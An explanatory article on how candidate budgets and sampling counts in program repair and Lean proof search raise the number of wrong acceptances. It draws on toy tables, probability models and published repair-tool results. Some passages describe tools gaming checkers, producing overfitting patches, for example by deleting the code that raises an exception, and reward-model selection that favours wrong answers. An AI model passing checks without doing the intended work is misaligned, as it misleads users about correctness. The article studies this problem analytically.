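# Candidate budgets and sampling counts in program repair and proof search

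## How repair tools and provers search, and how an accepted answer can be wrong

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in other software. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a criterion of correctness, usually a set of tests, and produces a patch, which is a small edit to the code. Similarly, an automated theorem prover takes a mathematical statement in a formal language and produces a proof that a computer can check. Both kinds of tool search by generating many candidates, each a single patch or proof attempt, and keeping one that passes an automatic checker, such as a test suite, or a proof assistant together with the scripts that run it.

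Checkers make it practical to generate thousands of candidates, because nobody has to read the ones that fail. But a checker usually tests only part of what people want, so some candidates pass without doing what the user intended.

### Repairing one small bug

*Automatic Programming* (2024) uses as its small example a program that takes the three sides of a triangle and names the kind of triangle. Here is a program of that sort with an invented bug:

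```
def classify(a, b, c):
    if a + b <= c or b + c <= a or a + c <= b:
        return "invalid"
    if a == b and b == c:
        return "equilateral"
    if a == b or b == c:
        return "isosceles"
    return "scalene"
```

Suppose the test suite has six tests: (1, 2, 9) is invalid, (5, 5, 5) is equilateral, (4, 4, 3), (3, 4, 4) and (4, 3, 4) are isosceles, and (4, 5, 6) is scalene. The program fails on (4, 3, 4), where it returns "scalene" because it never compares `a` with `c`.

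*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) describes how two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, search for a patch. To locate suspicious code, the tool first runs the program on every test and records which statements execute. It ranks statements higher if they run in more failing tests, in fewer passing tests, and later in the failing runs. In the triangle program, the final `return` and the isosceles condition rank highest.

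The tool then applies a fixed set of edits to those statements. One edit loosens a condition by adding "or P", where P compares a variable with a value it held during a failing run. The run on (4, 3, 4) gives three candidates, one for each variable. An extended version of the tools also compares variables with each other, which adds a fourth candidate, `a == c`. Finally, the tool runs each patched program on the tests.

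| Condition added with "or" | Result on the six tests | Answer for (2, 3, 4), a scalene triangle outside the suite |
|---|---|---|
| `a == 4` | fails on (4, 5, 6) | scalene |
| `b == 3` | passes all | isosceles |
| `c == 4` | passes all | isosceles |
| `a == c` | passes all | scalene |

A patch is plausible if it passes every test in the suite, even if it is incorrect. Long and Rinard call a patch correct only if it has no latent defects and introduces no new ones. Three of the four candidates are plausible, but only `a == c` is correct. On the input (2, 3, 4), it gives a different result from the other two plausible candidates.

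*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) sorts bad plausible patches by whether they fix only part of the bug, break something that used to work, or do both. The patch `b == 3` does both. The patched program still calls (5, 4, 5) scalene, so most of the bug remains, and it gets (2, 3, 4) wrong, which the original program got right.

The tests cannot distinguish these patches because a test suite is an incomplete specification of what the program should do (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022, *Program Repair*). Researchers call it overfitting when a patch passes the available tests but fails others. Overfitting can be cruder than in the triangle example. *Automatic Programming* points out that if a test requires only that the program raise no exception, a tool can satisfy it by deleting the code that raises the exception.

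A wrong acceptance is a candidate patch or proof that the checker accepts but that does not do what people intended.

### Searching for a proof

A prover's task begins with a formal statement. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the theorem that there is always a larger prime looks like this:

```
theorem larger_prime : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

In words, for every natural number n there is a prime p greater than n. One candidate proof might take p to be n! + 1, the product of the numbers from 1 to n, plus one. Lean rejects it because the step "p is prime" has no proof. For example, 4! + 1 is 25, which is not prime. Another candidate takes p to be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. That factor is greater than n, because a prime no greater than n divides n! and so cannot also divide n! + 1. Lean accepts this argument once every step is written out.

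People and language models mostly write such proofs with tactics, commands that build pieces of a proof automatically. According to the Lean reference manual, tactics produce proof terms, which are complete formal records of the argument, and a minimal program called the kernel only checks those terms. It therefore doesn't matter how a candidate was produced. A model can write nonsense most of the time, and each bad attempt only adds one rejected candidate.

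*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from an informal problem to a reported benchmark score: someone states the problem, someone translates it into Lean, a prover attempts it, the kernel checks the attempt, and a script adds up the results. The kernel guarantees that an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't guarantee that the other steps are correct.

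Lean cannot establish whether a theorem's statement is the one the user intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. If someone typed ∨ ("or") instead of ∧ ("and") in the theorem above, p = n + 1 would be enough to satisfy it, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of the unintended statement. A mistake can also make a statement impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so no proof of that version can pass the kernel.

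The kernel also can't prevent errors in the scripts around it. A script that records a failed build as a success will report a proof that the kernel never accepted. Test suites depend on their scripts in the same way. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, note that the exit status of a test run is informative only if it accurately reflects what the tests assert.

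The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, that exploited a kernel bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a report of the bug. Lean has since begun to ship with four additional kernels, one of which comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the reason for having several is that a bug in one checker will hopefully be absent from the next.

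In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, and the people who verified it kept these questions apart. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The formal statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
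- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the two.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the last of these is the kernel's own job.

In program repair, whether an acceptance is wrong mostly depends on the patch. For example, the same test suite accepts both `b == 3` and `a == c`. In proof search with a sound kernel and working scripts, wrong acceptances come from the statement being proved, and if that statement is too weak, every accepted proof of it is a wrong acceptance.

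### The order of search and when to stop

Enumerative tools go through a defined space of edits or proof steps in a fixed or heuristic order. The repair tools SPR and Prophet, for example, search the same space of edits in different orders. SPR follows hand-written priorities and tries edits to branch conditions first, while Prophet uses an order it has learned from human patches. A budget is the limit on the search for one task, measured in candidates, hours, tokens or money. A larger budget lets an enumerative tool get further through its space, but the tool cannot find a patch outside it.

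GenProg, an early repair tool, is less clearly enumerative because it picks and recombines edits at random. Smith, Barr and colleagues explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that people usually run it several times with different random seeds. Its edits still come from a defined space, since it only deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program. For questions about budgets, it belongs with the enumerative tools, although the order in which it tries edits changes from run to run.

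A sampling tool draws its candidates at random from a language model. The model can write almost any patch or proof, so the tool doesn't run out of candidates, but it may produce the same one many times. If the prompt stays the same and the draws are independent, the hundredth candidate is as likely to be right as the first. An enumerative tool with a good ordering instead tries its best guesses first. Coding agents run tests and revise their code based on the results, so their later candidates depend on earlier ones.

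The stopping rule matters as much as the source of the candidates. Gao and colleagues summarise search-based repair as a loop that takes the next candidate, validates it, and stops if it succeeds. Under this first-accept rule, a tool that tries the triangle program's candidates in the order of the table above rejects `a == 4` and returns `b == 3`. The correct patch is two places further down, so the tool never tests it. Long and Rinard say that wrong patches "block" a correct one when they validate first and keep the tool from reaching it.

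A tool can instead run until its budget runs out, collect every candidate that passed, and then choose among them by a ranking model, a vote or human review. For the triangle program, the pool would hold `b == 3`, `c == 4` and `a == c`, and a programmer would quickly pick the last. Real pools can be far larger, and choosing from them takes more effort. Wu and colleagues stress that a result for the best candidate in a large pool measures something different from a result for the first plausible patch under a fixed budget. A percentage of wrong patches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules produced it.

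### Counting wrong acceptances

The table below shows an invented tool on ten tasks. It follows the first-accept rule and has a budget of 50 candidates per task.

| Task | Candidate at which the tool stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | accepted, correct |
| 2 | 8 | accepted, correct |
| 3 | 2 | accepted, wrong |
| 4 | 50 | nothing accepted |
| 5 | 21 | accepted, correct |
| 6 | 14 | accepted, wrong |
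| 7 | 50 | nothing accepted |
| 8 | 37 | accepted, wrong |
| 9 | 5 | accepted, correct |
| 10 | 50 | nothing accepted |

Three of the seven candidates the checker accepted are wrong. The wrong share is the number of wrong acceptances divided by all acceptances, which is 3/7, or 43%. The wrong yield is the number of tasks that end in a wrong acceptance divided by all tasks attempted, which is 3/10, or 30%. Someone deciding whether to trust a patch the tool has just returned needs the wrong share, while a team estimating how many bad patches to expect from a backlog of a given size needs the wrong yield. Correctly solving tasks 4, 7 and 10 as well, with all other results the same, would lower the wrong share to 30% without changing the wrong yield.

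Published counts are often enough to calculate only one of these figures. *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018) ran five repair tools on 40 small buggy programs. The tools found 64 plausible patches for 15 of the programs, and three assessment techniques discarded 33 of the patches as overfitting. The wrong share, measured over patches, is therefore 52%. The wrong yield can't be calculated from these totals because it depends on which patch each tool returned for each program.

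Identifying wrong acceptances also requires a second check that uses more information than the first. Smith and colleagues used two independent test suites for each program, one to build the patch and the other to evaluate it. Held-out tests can miss faults too, so other researchers compare patches with the developer's own fix or ask people to assess them. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Errors in the second check therefore affect any estimate of the share of acceptances that are wrong.

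Papers use "false positive rate" to mean either the chance that the checker accepts a wrong candidate or the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong (the wrong share). In the toy table, the tool submitted 240 candidates. Assuming that the checker rejected no correct ones, four were correct and 236 were wrong, and the checker accepted three of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is then 1.3% in the first sense (3 of 236 wrong candidates) and 43% in the second (3 of 7 accepted candidates).

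Real figures differ in their denominators in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 of 229 patches that had passed generated tests failed a withheld evaluation, or 22%. They also cite a filter that caught 62 of 110 patches labelled incorrect, so 44% got through. The first percentage is a share of accepted patches and the second is a share of incorrect patches, so they don't show that one checker is twice as good as the other.

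With a limit of ten candidates per task, the toy tool would have returned four answers, one of them wrong. Raising the limit to fifty added three answers, two of them wrong. The table is invented, so it can't show whether real tools behave this way. Does more search produce more wrong acceptances, and can comparing the enumerative tools of the 2010s with the later language-model tools answer that?

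## Why more candidates lead to more wrong acceptances

A larger budget gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong candidate, but it also gives the tool more chances to find a correct one. Simple probability shows how these two effects change the wrong yield and the wrong share.

### One task

When a tool draws independent candidates for a single task, each candidate has probability a of being correct and accepted by the checker, and probability b of being wrong but accepted anyway. The checker rejects the rest. Both probabilities depend on the tool, the task and the checker. For example, if 30% of the candidates are correct, and a test suite accepts all of those and 1 in 70 of the wrong ones, then a = 0.30 and b = 0.70/70 = 0.01.

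Suppose the tool uses its whole budget of N candidates and keeps everything that passes. The chance that a given candidate is not a wrong acceptance is 1 − b, so the chance that none of the N is one is (1 − b)^N. The chance that the pool contains at least one wrong acceptance is therefore

1 − (1 − b)^N

With b = 0.01, this probability is 1% for one candidate, 9.6% for ten, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand. When N is well below 1/b, the probability is close to N × b, so doubling the budget nearly doubles it.

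An experiment in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) allows a rough check of this formula. The experiment collected a language model's solutions to maths problems as training data, after replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0". Any solution that matched one of these corrupted answers was therefore a wrong acceptance. The model matched a corrupted answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. If b is constant and set to give 4.3% at N = 2, the formula predicts about 30% at N = 16.

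Under the first-accept rule, the tool returns a wrong answer at candidate k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then wrongly accepts the next. The probability of that is (1 − a − b)^(k−1) × b. Adding this up for k from 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

The factor in square brackets is the chance that the tool returns anything at all. The fraction in front is the chance that a returned answer is wrong. Replacing b with a in the numerator gives the chance of returning a correct answer. A larger N raises the chances of returning a wrong answer and a correct one in the same proportion, so the wrong share on this one task stays at b/(a + b) for every budget.

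The remainder, a/(a + b), is the precision ceiling. As N grows, the chance of a correct answer approaches this ceiling. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.01, the ceiling is 96.8%, so 3.2% of returned answers are wrong. At N = 100, the full pool for the same task has a 63% chance of containing a wrong acceptance, but the first-accept rule rarely returns one because it nearly always stops at a correct candidate.

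A tool that collects every accepted candidate and picks one at random performs the same as one that takes the first accepted candidate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula covers both, since a random pick from the accepted pool is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes.

### A mixed set of tasks

Benchmarks and bug backlogs mix easy and hard tasks, and the wrong share over the whole set can rise as the budget grows, even though it is constant on every task. In this example, 50 easy tasks have a = 0.30, 50 hard tasks have a = 0.002, and b, the chance of a wrong acceptance per candidate, is 0.01 for all of them. The table gives the expected results under the first-accept rule. The last column is the marginal wrong share, which is the wrong share among only the acceptances added by the latest increase in budget.

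| Candidates per task | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share | Marginal wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 1.0 | 6% | – |
| 10 | 54.5 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 85.0 | 54.2 | 30.8 | 36% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 43% | 83% |

At every budget, 3.2% of the answers to easy tasks and 83% of the answers to hard tasks are wrong. A larger budget changes only the mix of easy and hard tasks answered. With one candidate per task, the tool returns about 15.5 answers to easy tasks and 0.6 to hard ones. By the tenth candidate it has answered 49 of the easy tasks and 6 of the hard ones, so nearly all later answers are to hard tasks.

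The same effect appears when following a single task without knowing which group it belongs to. The chance that the task is hard is 50% before the search and 97% after ten rejections. Half of the acceptances at the eleventh candidate are wrong, compared with 6% at the first, even though the draws for a given task are independent. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use a model of this kind to explain a rise they measured in code generation.

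The marginal wrong share matters most to someone deciding whether to raise a budget. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds about 6 correct answers and 24.5 wrong ones, even though the overall wrong share rises only from 12% to 36%, which sounds tolerable for some uses. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, and computing is free, a larger budget is worthwhile only while the marginal wrong share is below 1/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 20% for c = 4. In the example, going from 1 to 10 candidates is worthwhile for both values of c, but going from 10 to 100 is worthwhile for neither.

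*Mining or Synthesis?* contains a more general proof. It assumes that the checker accepts every correct candidate and a fixed fraction of wrong ones, and that all values of a between 0 and 1 are equally likely before sampling. For a task whose first acceptance comes at attempt N, the expected chance that the accepted candidate is wrong rises strictly with N and approaches 100%. In the table, the marginal wrong share levels off at 83% instead, because even the hard tasks have a = 0.002. A limit of 100% requires tasks on which a is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Real task sets may well include some that a given tool cannot solve, and every acceptance on those tasks is wrong.

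The wrong share rises with budget if the tasks that take longest to produce an acceptance also have the highest b/(a + b), but otherwise it can fall. In proof search with a sound kernel and working scripts, a faithful statement has b = 0, and a misformalised statement, one whose meaning differs from that of its informal original, has a = 0. Suppose a set has 90 faithful statements with a = 0.01 and 10 trivial misformalised ones with b = 0.5. One attempt per statement gives on average 0.9 correct proofs and 5 wrong acceptances, a wrong share of 85%. A thousand attempts per statement give about 90 correct proofs and 10 wrong acceptances, a wrong share of 10%. The wrong yield still rises, from 5% to 10%, because more budget can never lower it under the first-accept rule. If the misformalised statements were instead the hard ones to prove, the wrong share would rise too.

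### Counting the candidates in an enumerated space

For an enumerative tool, one can count the wrong candidates in its space that would pass all the tests. Suppose the space contains M distinct wrong candidates, and each of m tests catches each wrong candidate with probability e, independently of the other tests. A wrong candidate then passes all m tests with probability (1 − e)^m, so on average M(1 − e)^m wrong candidates pass.

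With M = 10,000 and e = 0.5, the expected number of wrong candidates that survive is about 10 after ten tests and 0.01 after twenty. At this value of e, one more test is enough to offset a doubling of the search space. The result is sensitive to e. If each test catches only 10% of the wrong candidates, about 3,500 survive ten tests, and it takes 88 tests to bring the expected number below one.

Real tests are much less independent than this. In the triangle program from the previous section, the patch `b == 3` gives a wrong answer only for scalene triangles with b = 3, and for isosceles triangles where a equals c and b is not 3. A tester could add a thousand invalid triangles, equilateral triangles and triangles with a = b without catching the error. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar case in a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted the numbers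 to integers, but it passed because the original tests used only integers.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 wrong candidates fail only on kinds of input that nobody thought to test, while each test still catches half of the others. Ten tests then leave about 110 wrong candidates, and twenty leave about 100. More tests of the same kind will never remove those 100. Whenever e varies from candidate to candidate, more wrong candidates survive than the average e would suggest, because the early tests remove mostly those that are easy to catch, and later tests catch a smaller share of the rest.

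The count of survivors gives the number of traps in the space, but which plausible patch the tool returns depends on the search order. Suppose the space contains r correct and w wrong patches that pass. If the order is random, the first plausible patch is equally likely to be any of these, so it is wrong with probability w/(r + w), whatever the budget. This is the finite version of b/(a + b). For the triangle program, which has one correct and two wrong plausible patches, the probability is two thirds.

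A good ordering lowers the share of early acceptances that are wrong. With such an ordering, a tool that has reached the ten-thousandth candidate without success has probably passed the region where a correct patch was likely. The share of wrong patches among the acceptances added by a larger budget can therefore rise as the budget grows, even if all tasks are equally difficult. A bad ordering can have the opposite effect.

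A longer time limit and a larger search space affect an enumerative tool differently. If the tool tries candidates in a fixed order and returns the first one accepted, a longer time limit never changes an answer it has already returned and can only add answers for tasks that had none. But adding new kinds of edit to the space can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because some of the new candidates may block the correct patch, in Long and Rinard's sense.

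### Repeated candidates and shared errors

The formulas for a single task still hold when samples repeat, because a and b are probabilities per draw and a second copy of a rejected patch fails again. Repeats do affect the number of distinct wrong candidates in a pool. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that accumulate their own discoveries, counts every invalid acceptance, including repeats, and notes that removing duplicates changes only the exact expression for a finite batch.

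A tool that discards duplicates before checking them behaves more like an enumerative one. A budget of 100 distinct candidates covers more of the search space than 100 draws, which can include repeats, so the tool reaches both correct and wrong acceptances sooner. Two tools with the same nominal N may therefore have tried different numbers of distinct candidates.

Repeated candidates are more likely to cause wrong acceptances when the checker gives inconsistent results. Some test suites are flaky, meaning that the same program sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If a wrong patch passes such a suite one time in twenty, a tool that submits it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting it accepted.

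Candidates can also depend on each other without being identical. Suppose a coding agent settles on a plan at the start of each run and then tries variations of it. Half of its plans are sound and have a = 0.30, the other half have a = 0.002, and b is 0.01 for both. The arithmetic is the same as in the table of easy and hard tasks, so the wrong share rises from 6% to 43% as N grows from 1 to 1,000 within a run, even though there is only one task. If the agent chose a new plan for every candidate, the draws would be independent with an average a of 0.151, and the wrong share would stay at 6% for any budget. Iyengar's proof assumes independent candidates within a task, and the paper warns that duplicates and near-duplicates may bias its predictions, especially at large N.

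One remedy is to check each candidate more than once. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that running an unreliable checker repeatedly on one answer can make its verdict more reliable if the runs are independent, whereas sampling different answers is a form of search. Repeated checks raise the precision ceiling only if they increase the ratio a/b.

Whether extra checks help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models acting as judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls helped very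 little. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances of correct ones by 7%. The judges' mistakes on GPQA were less alike, and voting removed many of them.

### Picking the top-scored candidate

Some checkers, such as reward models (models trained to rate answers), give a score instead of a verdict. A tool can draw N candidates and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Because this method always returns a candidate, its wrong share and wrong yield are equal. Both can rise with the budget even on a single task with independent candidates.

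Here is an invented scorer that gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of candidates with this score | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 20% |
| 9 | 29% | 90% |
| 8 | 70% | 5% |

If the tool breaks ties at random, it returns a correct answer 30% of the time with one candidate, 81% with ten, 46% with a hundred and 20% with a thousand. Ten candidates usually include one that scores 9 but rarely one that scores 10. A hundred usually include a 10, and most candidates that score 10 are wrong. As the budget grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the precision of the highest score. With a first-accept tool that takes any candidate scoring at least 9, 12% of accepted candidates are wrong at every budget, because that share depends on the average precision of all candidates at or above the threshold.

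In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of ranks. With 64 candidates, the selected one comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. Best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows only if, somewhere towards the top of the ranking, higher-scored candidates are correct less often. A scorer that performs well on average can therefore still select wrong candidates more often when the budget is large.

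They also work out which scoring errors cause this when a score equals true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, more candidates never hurt. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores increasingly come from large positive errors, and accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random pick. Normal errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones.

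In practice such declines seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, produced by four language models on five kinds of task and scored by learned reward models. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test on maths problems with 256 answers each, none of the four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. One did when the researchers withheld the question, with its accuracy on MATH-500 peaking at 4 candidates and ending six percentage points lower at 256. The same model showed no significant decline when they masked the question but kept the usual format, so missing information alone does not explain the failure.

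*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes both first-accept and top-score selection using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the fraction of correct candidates that a scorer accepts against the fraction of wrong ones it accepts, for every possible threshold. In the paper's version of first-accept, a larger computing budget means a stricter threshold, so the tool draws more candidates before it accepts one. The stricter threshold changes a and b, whereas raising only the maximum N does not.

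When the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, both methods approach the same accuracy as the budget grows:

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of candidates that are correct, and s is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. This slope is the probability that a correct candidate reaches the very top scores, divided by the probability that a wrong one does. With p = 0.3, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 81%, a slope of 1 gives 30%, the same as for a candidate picked at random, and a slope of 0.5 gives 18%.

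The two methods differ before they reach that limit. If the ROC curve is concave (it never gets steeper as the threshold loosens), first-accept with a suitable threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. Dorner and colleagues also saw this advantage in experiments with open language models, including one case where the curve was not quite concave.

They also show that one cannot predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. Early gains depend on how the scorer treats mediocre candidates, while eventual accuracy depends on how it treats the candidates it rates highest. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different scorers for up to three candidates, then diverged. Without further assumptions about the scorer, the same early results are compatible with an eventual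 accuracy of either 0% or 100%.

### When more budget does no harm

If b = 0 on every task, wrong acceptances cannot occur at any budget, and the only drawback of a larger search is the extra computation. Proof search on faithful statements comes close to this. Program repair would need a specification that rules out every wrong patch, such as tests covering every possible input of a program with very few inputs.

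Small budgets can also carry little risk when b is above zero. The chance of returning a wrong answer is at most N × b, so with b = 0.0001 and 20 candidates it is at most 0.2%. But if a system rarely returns wrong answers with 20 candidates, that is no evidence that it would be safe with 20,000.

Good ranking can make a large budget safe even when the checker accepts many wrong candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, the accuracy of best-of-N on a given task never falls as N grows. If some correct candidates also score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose only one candidate in a thousand is correct and scores that high. A tool that draws 1,000 candidates finds at least one of these 63% of the time, and one that draws 5,000 does so 99% of the time. The wrong candidates that passed the checker are still in the pool, but the ranking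 never selects them once a higher-scoring correct one is there. A first-accept tool with a loose threshold doesn't benefit in this way, because it stops before it can compare candidates.

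## Evidence from enumerative repair tools

Long and Rinard tested how enlarging the search space changes what SPR and Prophet return, using 69 real bugs in eight large open-source programs, among them the interpreter for the PHP language and the image library libtiff. They built 16 versions of the search space for each bug by varying three settings:

- The tools could edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements.
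- New conditions could either only test whether a variable equals a fixed value, or also use "<" and ">" and compare two variables, as in `a == c` for the triangle program.
- A replacement value could be either a single variable or constant, or also a short expression such as `x + y`.

The baseline is 200 statements with neither extension. For 24 of the 69 bugs, at least one of the 16 versions contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on every version for these 24 bugs, a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each. The tools kept searching after the first plausible patch, so the results include both the patch a first-accept tool would have returned and any later ones.

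### Wrong patches far outnumber correct ones

No version of the search space contained a correct patch for the other 45 bugs, and no bug had more than four correct patches in any version. Outside php, the explored part of the space typically contained hundreds to a thousand times as many plausible patches as correct ones. For example, Prophet's baseline runs produced 2,564 plausible patches for the 11 bugs in other programs, 7 of them correct, and 285 for the 13 php bugs, 18 of them correct.

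Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests. The other programs have between 12 and 773. For three of the php bugs, the tests rejected every wrong patch the tools tried.

These counts cover only the candidates that SPR and Prophet could try in 12 hours. A later tool, PraPR, can test every candidate in its search space because it edits compiled Java code directly, which makes each test quick. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran it on Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs, and obtained 1,988 plausible patches. Two people compared each patch with the developer's fix, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled 83 patches correct and 1,905 (96%) overfitting.

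In an earlier collection of 902 patches from 21 other tools, most of which stop at the first plausible patch, 73% were wrong. The tools also differ in the edits they try, so the gap between this figure and PraPR's 96% doesn't measure the effect of stopping early. Both figures are shares of patches, so a bug with fifty wrong plausible patches counts fifty times. The 96% is therefore not the chance that PraPR's top-ranked patch is wrong.

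*Practical Program Repair via Bytecode Mutation* (2018), which introduced PraPR, counts results by bug. It reports that PraPR found plausible patches but no correct one for more bugs than competing tools did, and suggests two reasons. PraPR ranks patches only by how suspicious the edited code is, without learning from past fixes. It is also fast enough to explore a large space of patches, while other tools often run out of time. A comparison between different tools can't separate these two explanations.

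### Larger spaces, fewer correct repairs

SPR and Prophet use templates, which are patches with a part left open, such as "or P" before the tool has chosen P. One template can produce many concrete patches. The table totals Long and Rinard's results across php and the other programs. For each tool, it divides the bugs that had a correct patch in the search space into three groups: those where a correct patch was the first to pass the tests, those where a wrong patch passed first, and those where nothing passed within 12 hours.

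| Search space | Average templates per bug | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Prophet: correct first / blocked / out of time | SPR: correct first / blocked / out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 34,000 | 16 | 12 / 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 / 1 |
| 200 statements (baseline) | 73,000 | 19 | 15 / 4 / 0 | 11 / 7 / 1 |
| 200, more conditions | 73,000 | 19 | 11 / 8 / 0 | 11 / 7 / 1 |
| 300, both extensions | 127,000 | 23 | 10 / 11 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 3 |
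| 2,000 statements | 852,000 | 20 | 11 / 5 / 4 | 7 / 7 / 6 |
| 2,000, both extensions | 930,000 | 24 | 6 / 11 / 7 | 7 / 9 / 8 |

Going from 100 to 200 statements helped both tools. No expansion beyond the baseline increased the number of bugs whose first plausible patch was correct. The largest space contained a correct patch for all 24 bugs, but Prophet returned one for only 6 of them, compared with 15 in the baseline space. Five bugs had a correct patch only in the expanded spaces, and Prophet found no correct patch for any of them within 12 hours.

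The tools performed best at their default size setting, which their developers had already evaluated on the same bugs. The best size may therefore differ for other programs.

Across the 24 bugs, the share of returned patches that were wrong rose for both tools between the baseline search space and the largest one. These figures include wrong patches returned when the space contained no correct one. Prophet's share rose from 7 of 22 (32%) to 11 of 17 (65%), and SPR's rose from 10 of 21 (48%) to 9 of 16 (56%). The number of bugs for which SPR returned a wrong patch fell from 10 to 9 because it ran out of time more often and returned fewer patches overall.

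These figures probably understate the problem for the full benchmark, because every patch that either tool returned for the 45 bugs with no correct patch in any version of the space would be wrong.

### Blocking and running out of time

With 200 statements, allowing more kinds of condition doesn't change the number of templates, but each template can produce more patches. Prophet lost four correct repairs this way, all because plausible but incorrect patches came before the correct ones. For one php bug, the correct template was 767th in the search order with or without the extra conditions. However, the extra conditions raised the number of plausible patches Prophet found from two to 38, and the correct patch moved from first to eleventh among them. SPR, which tries patches in a different order, lost no correct repairs from the same change.

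Without the extensions, editing 2,000 statements instead of 200 mostly causes more timeouts. The number of bugs that had a correct patch in the space but ran out of time rose from 0 to 4 for Prophet and from 1 to 6 for SPR, while the number of blocked bugs hardly changed. For another php bug, Prophet found the correct patch in the baseline space at the 10,954th template. With 2,000 statements, the correct template was 41,978th, and Prophet had tested only 33,781 templates and found no plausible patch when the 12 hours ended. At the same speed, it would have reached the correct template after about 15 hours.

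A longer time limit could therefore fix some of these cases, but not those where a wrong patch has already blocked the correct one. A bug in the web server lighttpd had both problems. The search space included its correct patch only when the search covered 2,000 statements, and the patch was then template 1,197,010 of 1,269,307. Prophet tested about 120,000 templates in 12 hours and found 54 plausible patches, all wrong. At that rate, it would have taken about five days to reach the correct template, and a tool that accepts the first plausible patch would have stopped long before then.

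If the tools had unlimited time in the largest space and correctly patched every bug that had run out of time, Prophet would repair 13 bugs correctly, fewer than the 15 it repaired in the baseline space in 12 hours. SPR would repair 15, compared with 11 in the baseline. This is the best case, since a longer search can also find a wrong patch first.

In the baseline space, Prophet ran out of time on two of these 24 bugs. Neither had a correct patch in that space, so more time could not have improved its results and might have made them worse.

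### How much the search order helps

SPR and Prophet return correct patches surprisingly often, given how many plausible patches are wrong, because both use information other than the tests to decide what to try first. Long and Rinard estimated the benefit by imagining a developer who reviews up to ten plausible patches for each bug, in the order the tool returns them, and stops at a correct one. In the baseline search space, the developer would find correct patches for 14 bugs with SPR after reviewing 98 patches in total, and for 16 bugs with Prophet after reviewing 84.

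A developer who reviewed the same pools in random order would be expected to repair about 12 bugs with either tool, and would need more than 120 reviews. Most of the benefit of Prophet's ordering came from programs with fewer tests. Outside php, it gave a correct patch for 5 bugs, compared with about 2 in random order. For php, the difference was smaller, 11 compared with about 10, because the tests had already removed most of the wrong patches.

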